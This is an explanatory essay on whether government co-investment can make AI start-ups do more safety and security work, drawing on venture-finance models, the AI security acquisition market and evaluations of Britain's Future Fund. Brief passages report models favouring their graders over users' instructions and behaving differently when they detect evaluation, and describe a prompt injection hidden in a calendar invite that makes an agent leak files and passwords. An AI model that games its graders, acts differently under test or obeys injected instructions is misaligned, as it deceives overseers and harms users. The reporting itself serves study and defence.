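# Can public co-investment steer AI start-ups toward safety and security work?

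## What is public co-investment, and when does it change anything?

In public co-investment, a government body invests in a private company in the same funding round as private investors, usually by buying shares or making a loan that converts into shares. Governments also support young technology firms through grants, ordinary loans and tax reliefs. *The Dance Between Government and Private Investors* (Bai, Bernstein and colleagues, 2022) examines 755 national programmes for financing new firms in 66 countries. It puts their combined budgets between 2010 and 2019 at an average of $156 billion a year, about as much as private venture funds invested. Excluding programmes that mainly lend, the average was more than $90 billion a year.

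A government could use the same tool to get more AI safety tooling (products that help developers or users find, prevent or limit harmful behaviour by AI systems) or AI assurance (testing, auditing or certifying those systems so that others can rely on claims about them). Its success would depend on whether the public money causes investment that would not otherwise happen, and on whether it changes what the firms build.

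### How a funding round works

A start-up with a prototype and few customers is a poor fit for a bank loan because it has no steady income to pay interest, so it sells shares instead. Suppose a company and its investors agree that it is worth £8 million, and the investors then pay £2 million for new shares. The company is now worth £10 million, and the investors own 20% of it. One of them, the lead investor, negotiates the price, examines the company most closely and often takes a board seat. The others mostly accept the lead's terms.

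Investors of this kind usually hold minority stakes, which leaves founders with most of the votes. The investors protect themselves through rights to information, contracts that tie control to the company's performance, and payment in stages, according to *Understanding Government Venture Capital* (Berger, Criscuolo and Dechezleprêtre, 2025), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Because the money comes in stages, a company that survives goes back to investors for a follow-on round, which is normally bigger. The OECD's *Leveraging venture capital for SMEs* puts a seed round at $1–4 million and a Series C round at $40–100 million. A private fund also has to sell its shares and repay its own backers within 7 to 12 years, so it has little reason to back a product that would take longer to make money.

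If a public fund supplies half of the £2 million, it gets 10% of the company and the private investors get the other 10%. Officials can then report a leverage ratio of one, meaning one pound of private money for each pound of public money. But the ratio would be the same whether private investors would otherwise have supplied the full £2 million, only half of it, or nothing. It therefore gives no information about the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same firm without the public money.

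### The public instruments

In a direct co-investment, a government-owned fund looks for companies but may invest only alongside a private partner. Finland's Tesi, Norway's Investinor and Germany's Coparion work this way. Berger and colleagues explain the restriction as a safeguard, since private investors risking their own money have good reason to avoid weak businesses. A matching fund leaves officials less discretion because it pays public money in a fixed ratio to the private money a company has raised. Under the European Angel Fund initiative, for instance, individuals choose companies to invest their own money in, and the public side adds to their investments on equal terms. Bai and colleagues found a matching requirement in 43% of the programmes they studied and in 48% of those that buy shares.

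A government can invest less directly by taking a stake in a private fund whose managers choose the companies. Private investors often get favourable terms for joining. Australia's Innovation Investment Funds repaid the government and private investors their capital with interest, then gave the private investors 90% of the remaining profit. Israel's Yozma programme let fund managers buy out the state's stake at cost plus interest within five years. Investing through a fund gives the government little say over any one company's product. The government is much more directly involved when it uses a strategic venture arm, such as In-Q-Tel in the United States or the National Security Strategic Investment Fund in Britain, which backs firms whose products a government wants to use.

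Unlike co-investment through an ordinary share purchase, grants and purchase contracts let the government specify what it is paying for. With a grant, the government funds a particular project and takes no shares, so it gives up any profit. With a purchase contract, it pays for a product or service that the supplier has to deliver. With an ordinary share purchase, the cash goes into the company's general account, and the managers spend it on whatever they think will make the company most valuable.

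### Additionality, deadweight, steering and selection

*The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's guidance on appraising spending proposals, distinguishes outcomes that a measure causes (additionality) from those that would have happened anyway (deadweight). Both depend on a comparison with "business as usual", in which people still act. For example, a founder turned down by one investor will approach another.

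Deadweight is often given as a share of cost. In an example from What Works Growth's *Understanding additionality and deadweight*, if 30% of a tax relief goes to businesses that would have opened, moved or expanded anyway, the deadweight is 30%. Some deadweight is inevitable in most schemes. A funding round is partly additional if public money makes it close a year earlier, or raise £3 million instead of £2 million. The DCED's *Demonstrating additionality in working with the private sector*, a summary for aid donors, adds that public support may make an investment "simply better" in its results. That comes close to steering, which means changing what a firm develops from what it would have developed without the public money.

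Selection is easy to mistake for steering. It is a difference between backed and unbacked firms that existed before the investment. Berger, Calligaris and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate venture capital and start-up innovation in the digital age*, give a good illustration from the private sector. They studied 240 corporate investors and more than 44,000 start-ups, and found that the corporations picked technology-intensive firms with large patent portfolios. After the first corporate investment, the innovation intensity of those firms fell relative to the comparison group. Someone who looked only at the list of backed companies would conclude that corporate money makes start-ups inventive. (The later fall need not be the investors' doing either.)

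A scheme can succeed on additionality and fail on steering, as when public money rescues a firm that then builds what it had already planned. The reverse also happens. A firm with three private offers takes the public one, so total investment does not rise, but the firm builds a security feature it would have left out because the contract requires it. Which of these counts as failure depends on the scheme's aim. Berger and colleagues distinguish public funds that aim at scale (more venture money overall) from those that aim at scope (money for particular technologies, regions or founders).

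### When public money makes a project happen

A project may cost *c*, return *v* to its investors on average, and bring benefits worth *e* to outsiders. For example, a tool that finds a flaw in a widely used AI system protects people who never paid for the tool. Economists call such an effect an externality. The UK government gives externalities and public goods such as national security as standard reasons for public action.

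Private investors count only *v*. If *v* is at least *c* they fund the project, and public money changes nothing. If *v* is below *c* they decline. Public money can then change the outcome, but it is worth spending only if *v* + *e* exceeds *c*. With a cost of 10, three cases look like this:

| Return to investors (*v*) | Benefit to outsiders (*e*) | Private investors alone | Effect of public money |
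|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | Fund it | None: the spending is deadweight |
| 8 | 5 | Decline | Project goes ahead, net gain of 3 |
| 8 | 1 | Decline | Project goes ahead, net loss of 1 |

The project in the bottom row is wholly additional, but funding it would still be a mistake. Its cost also includes what the same people and premises would have produced elsewhere. A subsidised start-up hires engineers whom another firm, perhaps a more productive one, would have employed.

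To get the middle project built, the government has to accept worse terms than the private investor. Suppose it offers half of the cost for half of the shares. The investor pays 5 and gets back half of 8, which is 4. This cuts the private loss from 2 to 1, but the investor still declines. To close the deal, the government has to leave the investor at least five-eighths of the shares for half of the money. At five-eighths, the investor breaks even, while the government pays 5 and recovers 3, spending a net 2 to obtain benefits worth 5. If the government asks for no shares, its 5 is a grant, and the investor pays 5 for a return of 8, a windfall of 3.

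So a public fund that invests on equal terms and must earn a market return cannot get this project funded. In the top row, the same fund would pay 5, receive 6, and report a profit and a leverage ratio of one, even though its investment changed nothing.

In a fuller version of this model by Bai and colleagues, a project costs 1, succeeds with probability *p*, and on success pays *R* to its owners and *σ* to outsiders. A venture capitalist's advice and contacts multiply the chance of success by *β*, which officials cannot do. Private investors fund a project alone when the expected payoff to its owners, *pβR*, is at least 1. When it is less than 1, the government can attract them by offering a larger share of the equity than their share of the investment. Private money therefore funds the best projects, public and private money together fund the next best, and the government alone funds weaker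 ones if the benefits to outsiders are high enough.

The multiplier explains why a government would give away shares instead of investing alone. Suppose the private investor's help raises the chance of success in the middle row by a quarter. Without that help, *v* drops from 8 to 6.4 and *e* from 5 to 4. The project is then worth 10.4 in total and costs 10, so the gain shrinks from 3 to 0.4.

All of this assumes that everyone knows the project's prospects, but officials usually don't. When they require matching, a private investor's willingness to join is evidence that the project is not hopeless, but also that it might have found private money anyway. The OECD observes that because public venture funds must earn returns and almost always invest alongside private money, they tend to end up in the sectors that private funds already like. Bai and colleagues reject the suspicion that officials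 use matching merely to back likely winners, finding it inconsistent with their data. But those data cover programme design and country-level patenting, so they don't show how many individual deals would have gone ahead without public money.

Public money on equal terms can still matter when something other than a poor return keeps investors away. They may be short of cash in a downturn, or the cost of checking the company may put them off. If a project costs 10 and returns 10.5, but an investor must spend 1 to find that out, the investor stays away. A public fund that has already checked the company can lower that cost. *Government Venture Capital Funds* (Bertoni and Quas) lists this pre-screening among the reasons why public money might attract private money (crowding in) rather than displace it (crowding out). Public backing that signals quality in this way is called certification.

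### When public money changes what a firm builds

Whether co-investment changes what a firm builds requires a different model, because the firm may have no trouble raising money. Suppose it has the staff to build either product A, worth 10 to its owners after costs, or safety product B, worth 7, but not both. If a public fund buys 20% of the company at a fair price, the other owners' 80% is worth 8 with A or 5.6 with B, so they still prefer A. The size of the stake makes no difference, since a share of 10 is always more than the same share of 7.

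If the firm receives a payment only for building B, any amount above 3 changes its choice. With a payment of 4, B is worth 11 to the firm and A is still worth 10. If the firm gets the same 4 whichever product it builds, A is worth 14 and B is worth 11, so it still builds A. The tied payment is good value only if B brings outsiders at least 3 more than A does. Otherwise, the public has paid to replace a better product with a worse one.

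A condition without a payment can also fail. If the firm can get equally good money elsewhere, accepting a duty to build B costs it 3, so it will take the other offer. It will accept the condition only if the public investor brings something worth more than 3 that rival investors do not, such as a generous share price or a useful contact. Colonnelli, Li and Liu, in *Investing with the Government* (2023), found that political interference in decisions was the main reason private firms in China found government investors unattractive. Most of these firms were venture investors rather than start-ups, but a founder choosing between offers faces much the same calculation.

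Untied money changes what the firm builds in only one case. Suppose the firm wants to build both A and B, could hire the staff for both, and lacks only the cash. An ordinary share purchase then lets it add B, and its owners gain 17 instead of 10. For this to happen, private investors must have failed to fund a profitable product, as sometimes happens to young firms. B must also be the firm's next choice. If the managers are considering a product C worth 8, the money goes to C.

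### Two routes to more safety work

A government that wants more safety work can choose firms that already do it and could not otherwise raise the money. The fund has to find such firms and offer terms that close the gap between *v* and *c*, but it does not have to persuade them to do safety work. This approach works through selection, so control over who gets the money matters most. At Germany's High-Tech Gründerfonds, a seed fund that the state and industry finance together, a ministry appoints three of the five members of each investment committee. Public money may also lead other investors to companies they would have neglected, as Bertoni and Quas note. Another OECD working paper, *What is the role of Government Venture Capital for innovation‑driven entrepreneurship?*, concludes that government funds can direct capital to overlooked firms, particularly in partnership with private investors.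 The benefit depends on the firms actually being overlooked. A fund that held only AI safety companies could still have added no safety work, if every one of them had a private offer.

The other route is to change what a given firm does, and for that the public investor needs a lever that acts on the choice between A and B. Four are available:

- **Conditions** make some or all of the money depend on building B, for instance through payment in stages as the work proceeds.
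- **Board influence** gives the public investor a voice, though seldom a majority, when the managers decide what to build.
- **Introductions to customers** raise the value of B itself. A buyer whose order is worth 2 to the firm lifts B from 7 to 9, and a tied payment just above 1 is then enough.
- **Certification** can make it easier for the firm to raise private money, and if the public backing is specifically for B, easier to raise it for B.

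## Which AI safety and security work do private investors already fund?

A public fund that selects AI safety firms adds something only if private investors would have underfunded those firms. That is hard to believe of some firms, such as the start-up Zenity, whose software monitors companies' AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks. On 3 December 2026 F5, an American seller of network and security software, announced that it would buy Zenity for about $700 million, which is $200 million more than Zenity's last valuation, according to *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (Deutscher, 2026). Private investors have little reason to fund a public record of AI accidents, which has no customers and no shares to sell.

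Between these extremes, private funding depends mostly on how much of the benefit a seller can charge for. It differs across four kinds of work: protecting AI systems in use from attack and misuse; testing, auditing and insuring them; research, sold as a product or service, into how models work and how to make them behave as intended; and shared resources, such as test methods and incident data, whose benefits no single customer can keep to itself.

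### Protection from attack and misuse

*F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (Otto, 2026) gives an example from F5 in which an attacker hides an instruction in a calendar invitation. An AI agent that processes the invitation follows the instruction and exposes files and passwords without exceeding its permissions. Zenity's software lists the agents in a company's network and the tools and data each can reach. It flags excessive permissions, such as permission to alter a database that the agent only needs to read. If an agent breaks the customer's rules, the software blocks the action or shuts the agent down.

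The customer pays because it would bear much of the loss from such an attack. Outsiders also benefit, since the files may hold their records, but the seller can charge for a good part of the total benefit. F5 expects to close its purchase of Zenity by April 2027 and then gain $20 million in revenue from it this financial year. The price is 35 times that amount, so F5 is paying mainly for growth it hopes for.

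Other security companies are also buying start-ups. SailPoint paid a reported $200 million for Entro in June 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M*). CrowdStrike's November deal for Fiddler AI and Dreadnode was reported at $495 million (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*). The buying had started by 2025, when Palo Alto Networks acquired Protect AI and F5 agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI, another AI security firm.

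Investors in these start-ups can get their money back quickly, which will appeal to private funds because they have their own backers to repay. WideField Security announced an $11.3 million Series A round in October 2025, and by June 2026, eight months later, Cisco had agreed to buy it (Kovar, 2026, *Cisco Bets On WideField Security Acquisition To Tackle Agentic AI Security Gap*). Cisco had already bought two other firms, Galileo and Astrix Security.

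Firms that remain independent are raising rounds of every size. HiddenLayer raised $100 million in September 2026 to expand its protection of running AI systems (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). Dante Security, whose software traces each agent's actions to the employee responsible for it, raised a $10 million seed round in November (Orbach, 2026, *Former Imperva executives raise $10 million Seed to secure AI agents*). DataTribe, an investment firm that tracks the whole American market, found that most AI security start-ups were working on agents in the third quarter of 2026 (summarised in Zorz, 2026, *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*). In July alone, Cyera announced a $1 billion deal for Oasis Security and Okta announced a deal for Permiso, both to acquire agent security.

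### Testing, auditing and insurance

A lot of testing is protection at an earlier stage. Dreadnode runs simulated attacks on a customer's agents, using more than 100 intrusion techniques, and ranks the weaknesses by severity. Fiddler lets developers compare combinations of models and settings before release to find the least risky one. The customers are fixing their own flaws, so they have the same reason to pay as Zenity's customers. CrowdStrike is acquiring both companies for a reported $495 million, about four-fifths of it for Fiddler, according to CBINEWS's *CrowdStrike收购两家AI安全初创，据报耗资4.95亿美元* (2026), which also describes their products. It plans to add the testing to its existing security platform (Otto, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*, 2026). Irregular, which tests the most advanced models for security risks on behalf of their developers, announced $80 million of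 private funding in September 2025.

Certification is a different business because the people who rely on the result usually don't pay for it. A software vendor will pay an auditor if a certificate wins it customers. This works when the customers know enough to insist on one, as a bank might, but less well when the people at risk are members of the public who never chose the product. Businesses do pay for compliance, though. The software company Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI in August 2026 partly for its governance and compliance tools, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026).

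Insurers might close some of the gap, since those that must pay for accidents have their own reason to demand tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which combines insurance for AI agents with an audit standard, launched in July 2025 with $15 million in seed funding, a small sum compared with the prices above. Insurers also gain nothing by testing for harms that their policies exclude.

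Only a handful of developers could buy testing of the most capable models, and they also decide what a tester may see. In November 2026 OpenAI named four outside assessors that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on secure premises, conflicts of interest and publication. Apollo Research will have six people spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will take six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, and describes the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

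It is doubtful whether this amounts to a market. The evaluator Apollo Research had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model comes too late, partly because serious dangers can arise while the developer is still using the model internally, and had asked for the same access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made the same complaint, though his *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that no one had forced OpenAI to do any of this. The developer therefore chooses how much scrutiny to accept, and the public has no say in the contract,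 although it may have the most to gain from an unfavourable report.

METR and Transluce are also non-profits, so a public fund could not buy shares in them. Having investors would not necessarily help, because an evaluator that owed its shareholders a return would depend on sales, and its largest potential customers would be the companies it was evaluating.

### Interpretability and alignment research

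Interpretability is the study of how models work internally, and alignment research tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. For years most of this work was done in universities, non-profits and AI companies' own laboratories. Goodfire has turned it into a business. It raised a $50 million Series A, then $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. B Capital led the later round, and Salesforce Ventures, Lightspeed and Eric Schmidt took part.

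By November OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than four times that valuation, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Altman and other leaders talked to Goodfire several times while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's own AI had caused security breaches during the summer. The developer wanted interpretability because it had a problem of its own to solve. (Goodfire, which also has Anthropic's backing, is now one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, which is presumably the sort of relationship that rules on conflicts of interest are for.)

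Goodfire can charge for its platform, on which customers inspect and modify models, and for projects with partners such as Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, but it can't charge everyone who benefits from its published research. If a company that competes with other AI developers bought Goodfire, the new owner would have reason to keep new methods to itself.

One company's success is weak evidence about a whole field. Apollo Research also offers a product, Watcher, and so does Transluce, with Docent, but these help people monitor and analyse agents, for which there was already demand. A method for aligning future systems that has no use in today's products would be much harder to sell. The big developers fund such research themselves, but an independent start-up doing the same work would need an investor willing to wait for a developer to want it.

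### Shared resources

Test methods and incident reports are most useful when everyone uses them, but they are hard to sell because competitors can use them without paying. Reporting an accident also embarrasses the company involved, while its rivals benefit from what it learned.

Private firms produce some shared resources as a by-product. Zenity's research arm, with more than 30 threat researchers, co-leads work on a public list of the ten main risks in agent software, published by the non-profit OWASP. Helping to write the list builds Zenity's reputation, and readers who worry about the risks may become customers. The same motive would not lead a firm to document dangers its product can't address.

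The rest comes from organisations that don't need to earn a return. A non-profit runs the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms. The industry consortium MLCommons publishes a shared safety benchmark, and the British government's AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its software for testing models. Some shared resources do attract private money, because consortium members can split the cost of a benchmark they all need. That money comes as membership fees rather than investment in a start-up.

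### Is AI safety underfunded?

Private investors may fund too little safety work because some of its benefits go to outsiders, as in the earlier cost-and-benefit model. Suppose an AI failure would cost other people $50 billion, and the company responsible is worth $5 billion. A test that lowers the chance of failure by one percentage point is worth $500 million to society. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so the test would be worth only $50 million to it, even if the law made it pay for all the damage it could. If the victims couldn't prove what had caused their losses, the company would have reason to spend even less on the test. Investors may therefore turn down a test that would benefit society by much more than it costs.

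Customers, insurers and AI developers already pay for much safety work because failures hurt them too. Between June and December 2026, the acquisitions of Entro, Oasis Security, Fiddler AI, Dreadnode and Zenity had announced or reported prices totalling about $2.4 billion. AI developers are also among the buyers. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Kovacs, 2026) lists Anthropic and Cohere among the companies that announced significant cybersecurity deals in October.

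The figures support this reply for protection. Customers are buying security for their own data and systems, and investors have noticed. The figures give much less support for independent evaluation, where the clearest recent case is a voluntary pilot, and almost none for shared resources. The $2.4 billion paid for preventing the $50 billion failure in the example only where the same product also protected the customer.

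A high total of private investment also doesn't prove that society spends enough on protection, because the total leaves out projects that investors refused. Even when a field gets less money than would be best for society, a public fund that invests on market terms may mostly back projects that private investors would have funded anyway.

Some good firms may still miss out. According to DataTribe, venture capital is concentrating in fewer, larger rounds. A few years ago, by a common rule of thumb, a start-up needed about $1 million in annual recurring revenue before a Series A. DataTribe now puts the figure for a strong Series A closer to $3 million. The number of Series A deals has hardly changed since early 2025, while more seed-funded companies are hoping for one. In cybersecurity, seed deals have fallen for two quarters in a row, though DataTribe says this may be ordinary variation.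 An AI security firm with $1 million in revenue could therefore be sound and still fail to raise money. But these pressures affect American start-ups in every sector, and many of the firms investors turn down have products that few people want.

### Safety products that make AI more capable or easier to sell

In its announcement, Goodfire presents interpretability as a way to make AI safe, build better models and make scientific discoveries. The company used it in training to halve the rate at which a language model made things up. It also examined a biological model and identified a new class of markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. These useful results help to explain the company's $1.25 billion valuation, because they gave investors a reason to want a share even if they didn't value safety for its own sake.

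Security products have a similar effect on sales. F5's chief executive promised to stop agents' wrong actions "without slowing the right ones", an assurance companies need before they give agents more to do. If a tool halves the chance that any one agent causes an incident, and the customer responds by running three times as many agents, incidents rise by half. The customer may be better off, since it gets three times the work done, but outsiders may be worse off. The commercial appeal that attracts private money can therefore reduce the public benefit that would justify a subsidy.

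Measuring safety presents the same difficulty. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used ordinary capability tests to give each of dozens of language models a single score, then checked how closely results on safety benchmarks followed that score. Results on some benchmarks followed it closely, including those on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A developer could improve its result on such a benchmark just by building a more capable model. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions) was much less closely related to capability. On another test, more capable models tended to show more knowledge that could help someone make weapons.

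More recent work has found problems that further training may aggravate. Apollo Research reports that, in its joint research with OpenAI, models increasingly favoured the preferences of whatever was grading them over users' instructions as reinforcement learning (training by reward) went on. The two organisations also found that a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behaviour, so a good result may partly reflect the model recognising the test. These results don't overturn the finding about benchmarks that follow capability, but they count against the hope that models will become safer simply by becoming more capable. Developers already spend heavily on capability, so a public investor that pays a firm to improve a score that rises with capability is likely to be funding deadweight.

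### Ordinary security with an AI label

The term "AI security" can refer to using AI to defend computers, defending people against AI, or defending AI against attackers, which are different kinds of work. Corma raised $125 million to train models for cybersecurity work (Deutscher, 2026, *Corma raises $125M to train cybersecurity-optimized foundation models*). Daylight announced an $80 million round under a headline about surging AI threats, but its main service combines AI agents with human experts to detect and respond to cyberattacks of any kind. Both companies are open about what they do, but adding their rounds to those of HiddenLayer and Dante Security would raise the reported total for AI security from $110 million to $315 million.

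DataTribe avoids this by counting the use of AI in security operations as a separate category. It is harder to separate AI security from identity software, which controls who may log in to what. Zorz describes the Oasis Security and Permiso deals as purchases of agent security but cites them as examples of a revival in identity products. Cisco wanted WideField for its data on the activity of people, AI agents and other software. A product that manages passwords and permissions for ordinary programs may need little change to manage them for agents, and its owner has a strong incentive to advertise the new use. If a public scheme then funds "AI security", the firm can qualify by changing how its website describes the product.

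### Where public investment is most likely to be deadweight

Private investors already back protection start-ups from the seed stage onwards. Customers pay for protection to avoid their own losses, and large security companies are competing to buy the start-ups. A public fund would need evidence that a particular firm could not raise the money privately. A firm in a country with few venture investors is more likely to have that evidence than one in California.

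Testing, auditing and insurance come next, but private funding varies widely within this group. Investors fund tests that help a customer fix its own product almost as readily as they fund protection. They fund independent evaluation on the public's behalf less readily, so the risk of deadweight, or public money paying for work that private investors would have funded anyway, is much lower there.

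Interpretability and alignment research comes third, by a narrow margin. Public investment in a company like Goodfire would almost certainly be deadweight, at least while developers are considering multibillion-dollar offers. The field ranks lower because some of its firms have no such product. Their research might matter a great deal to future systems, but it produces nothing that customers want this year.

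Shared resources carry the least risk because so little private money is available for them, but they are also the worst fit for co-investment. A public incident database, for example, has no profits to share and usually no private funding round to join, so a government that wants such a database will generally have to use a grant or a contract.

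## How can an evaluator tell whether a deal would have happened anyway?

An evaluator can't observe what would have happened without the public money, so they have to estimate it. The usual kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, are the leverage ratio, recipients' own statements, a comparison with similar firms that got no public money, and a comparison of firms on either side of a funding cut-off or of winners and losers in a funding lottery.

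Britain's Future Fund shows how much the answer can depend on which evidence the evaluator uses. The government created the fund during the Covid-19 pandemic for young companies that were struggling to sell shares. The fund lent £1.14 billion to 1,190 companies in 2020 and 2021, according to the British Business Bank's *Future Fund evaluation report* (2023). Each company could borrow between £125,000 and £5 million if it raised at least as much from private investors, and the loan could convert into shares.

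The British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, ran the scheme. In a statement to the public inquiry into the pandemic, it says it sent the government a formal notice of its reservations, partly about value for money, shortly before the launch (British Business Bank, 2025). The minister responsible had officials direct the bank in writing to go ahead.

### The leverage ratio

The Future Fund's matching requirement excluded any company that would have brought its leverage ratio below one, so its ratio of at least one can't be evidence that the scheme worked.

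A higher ratio is no better as evidence. Suppose a scheme invests £10 million in a group of start-ups, and private investors put £40 million into the same funding rounds. The leverage ratio is four. The scheme's effect depends on how much the private investors would have put in without it:

| Private investment without the scheme | Private investment with the scheme | Private investment caused | Total investment caused |
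|---|---|---|---|
| £50 million | £40 million | −£10 million | £0 |
| £40 million | £40 million | £0 | £10 million |
| £15 million | £40 million | £25 million | £35 million |

In the top row, private investors wanted to buy all the shares on offer, and the scheme took a fifth of them. Additionality is therefore zero, and the public money crowded out an equal amount of private money. An evaluator can conclude from the ratio only that the scheme caused no more than £40 million of private investment in those rounds.

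Judging a fund by its leverage ratio, the amount of private money invested per pound of public money, can push it towards deals that would have happened anyway. A fund that puts £1 million into a popular £10 million round gets a ratio of nine but may change nothing. If it puts £5 million into a £10 million round that would otherwise have collapsed, the ratio is only one, but the whole £10 million is additional.

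The wording of official reports can make it unclear whether public money caused private investment or only accompanied it. The British Business Bank's *Impact Report 2025* lists £1.2 billion of public funding and £3.0 billion "in additional private sector capital" invested alongside it. "Additional" may mean only that the private money came on top of the Bank's own, but a reader could easily think that the Bank's funding caused the private investment.

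### Recipients' own statements

An evaluator can also ask the companies. RSM UK Consulting did this in its third-year evaluation of the Future Fund for the British Business Bank, published in September 2025. According to the Bank's *Future Fund was critical for business survival finds independent assessment*, 70% of the recipients surveyed said they would have closed within 12 to 36 months without the money.

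Founders know things that aren't in any database, such as how many investors had turned them down and when their cash would run out. But they can't know whether the next investor would have agreed, or whether they could have survived by cutting staff. They also have little reason to play down the help they received, especially if they may ask the government to invest again.

The answers also depend on what the survey asks and when. The British Business Bank's *Half of Future Fund recipients say their businesses may have closed* reports that 48% of recipients in the first-year survey said their company would probably have closed. The later question gave companies up to three years in which to fail, which might explain some of the rise. Hindsight could also have contributed, as could the loss of companies that had failed by the third year, since the money seems to have worked for those still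 around to answer.

Other pandemic schemes offer a rough comparison. HM Treasury's *Covid-19 Business Support Meta-Evaluation* (2025), which reviewed evaluations of 15 schemes, cites estimates that support prevented insolvency for about 4% of recipients of one loan scheme and 20% of recipients of the furlough scheme, which helped employers pay wages. Other estimates fall between these two. Most firms on those schemes had customers and income. Start-ups that live on investors' money are more fragile, so a higher figure for the Future Fund is believable, but 70% is three and a half times the highest of these estimates.

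An evaluator would learn more by asking how many months of cash the company had, which investors had made written offers, and on what terms, than by asking whether it would have survived without public money. The company can support those answers with documents and give them before it knows whether it will get the money.

### Interviews without a comparison group

Future Fund: Breakthrough is a separate scheme that buys shares in research-intensive companies at a later stage. It began in 2021 with £375 million. British Patient Capital, a subsidiary of the Bank, manages the scheme and invests directly alongside private investors. By August 2023 it had invested or committed £111.4 million in 16 companies, alongside £724 million from other investors, a leverage ratio of 6.5.

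The research firm Ipsos UK evaluated the scheme using market data, the scheme's own records and 40 interviews with people involved in it or working in the relevant sectors. The British Business Bank's *Future Fund: Breakthrough* announcement of the results reports that the scheme was "directly increasing funding round sizes and crowding in third party capital". Interviewees thought the public investor's involvement signalled a company's potential, the certification effect described earlier. They may well be right, but the announcement describes no comparison group that could confirm it.

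One of the supporting figures is weaker than it looks. The scheme's rounds were worth £35 million, compared with a median of £21.2 million for later-stage deep technology companies in Britain. But at the time the scheme could join only rounds of at least £30 million, so its rounds would have been larger than the median even if it had not increased the size of any of them.

The evaluation was more useful on the scheme's design. The fund could not lead a deal, so it depended on another investor to set the terms, and by then private investors might already have agreed to provide much of the money. Ipsos UK concluded that the scheme could achieve more additionality by leading deals and investing earlier. The Bank responded by lowering the minimum round to £20 million and letting the fund issue its own term sheets, which set out an investment's proposed terms.

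### Comparison with matched firms

For the second-year study of the Future Fund, RSM used propensity score matching to compare recipients with other companies in Beauhurst, a database of fast-growing British firms. In this method, the evaluator first estimates how likely each company was to get a loan, given its region, sector, credit rating, use of the furlough scheme and other recorded traits. The evaluator then compares recipients with companies that were about as likely to get a loan but did not. If a ten-person software firm in Leeds had a 30% chance of getting a loan and got one, the evaluator compares it with a firm that had about the same chance but got none.

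The British Business Bank's *Year 2* (2023) report gives results for 504 recipients and 235 comparison firms:

| Outcome | Recipients | Matched firms |
|---|---|---|
| Still active | 92% | 97% |
| Growth in total fundraising over 2021 and 2022 | 97% | 54% |
| Firms that raised money in 2022 | 47% | 33% |
| Growth in turnover over 2021 and 2022 | 16% | 34% |
| Growth in company valuations in 2022 | 14% | 64% |

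Recipients did better at raising money and worse on survival and sales. The survival gap was only weakly significant, so chance could plausibly explain it. RSM did not run significance tests on measures with more than one data point, so the gaps in growth over two years may also be partly due to chance.

The fundraising result is the best evidence in the scheme's favour, but it looks less impressive in pounds than as growth rates. Recipients raised just under £1.3 billion in 2022, about £2.6 million per firm in the sample. The matched firms raised £0.7 billion, or about £3.0 million each. The growth rates imply that recipients had raised roughly £1.3 million each in 2020 and the matched firms £1.9 million, so the average rose by about £1.3 million for recipients and about £1.0 million for the matched firms. The scheme may have caused that difference. But the Future Fund was meant for companies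 having a bad year, and a company that has an unusually bad year for raising money often recovers the next year.

Recipients also gained their lead early. Their fundraising rose by about 150% in 2021, compared with 48% for the matched firms, but fell by 22% in 2022, while the matched firms' fundraising rose by 4%.

RSM suggested that recipients' sales grew slowly because they were focusing on research and development. All six recipients it interviewed gave similar explanations, though RSM called the evidence inconclusive. It also warned that start-ups usually take at least three years to show the effects of an investment.

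### What matching cannot remove

Matching removes only the recorded differences between companies. Suppose two companies have the same sector, size and credit rating, but one has two years of cash and the other has three months. The one with three months of cash is more likely to apply for public money. Suppose also that 92% of such applicants survive with the money and 60% would have survived without it, while 97% of companies with plenty of cash survive without it. The money raises the applicants' survival rate by 32 percentage points, but an evaluator who can't see the bank balances will compare 92% with 97% and report a fall of 5 points.

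Some of the difference between the Future Fund's companies and the comparison firms was still visible after matching. The comparison firms were slightly more mature, which RSM interpreted as a sign of lower risk. That may explain why more of them survived. It explains their faster growth in turnover less convincingly, because a small company with something to sell can usually double its sales more easily than an established one.

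Matching could also overstate the scheme's effect. Every recipient had found a private investor willing to put in at least as much as the government, which is a sign of quality that some comparison firms may have lacked. That investor might also have made it easier for the recipient to raise money later, and matching could attribute this help to the scheme.

According to Quinn's *Covid Era Future Fund Claims Growth, But at Steep Cost to Taxpayers*, the Bank's chief executive reportedly warned at the outset that the fund would attract only "second-tier" firms that could not find investment elsewhere. This was a serious objection on value for money, but such firms are also the ones whose deals are least likely to have happened without public money. A fund that attracted only first-rate companies with several private offers would have had healthier accounts, but more of its money would have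 gone to deals that would have happened anyway.

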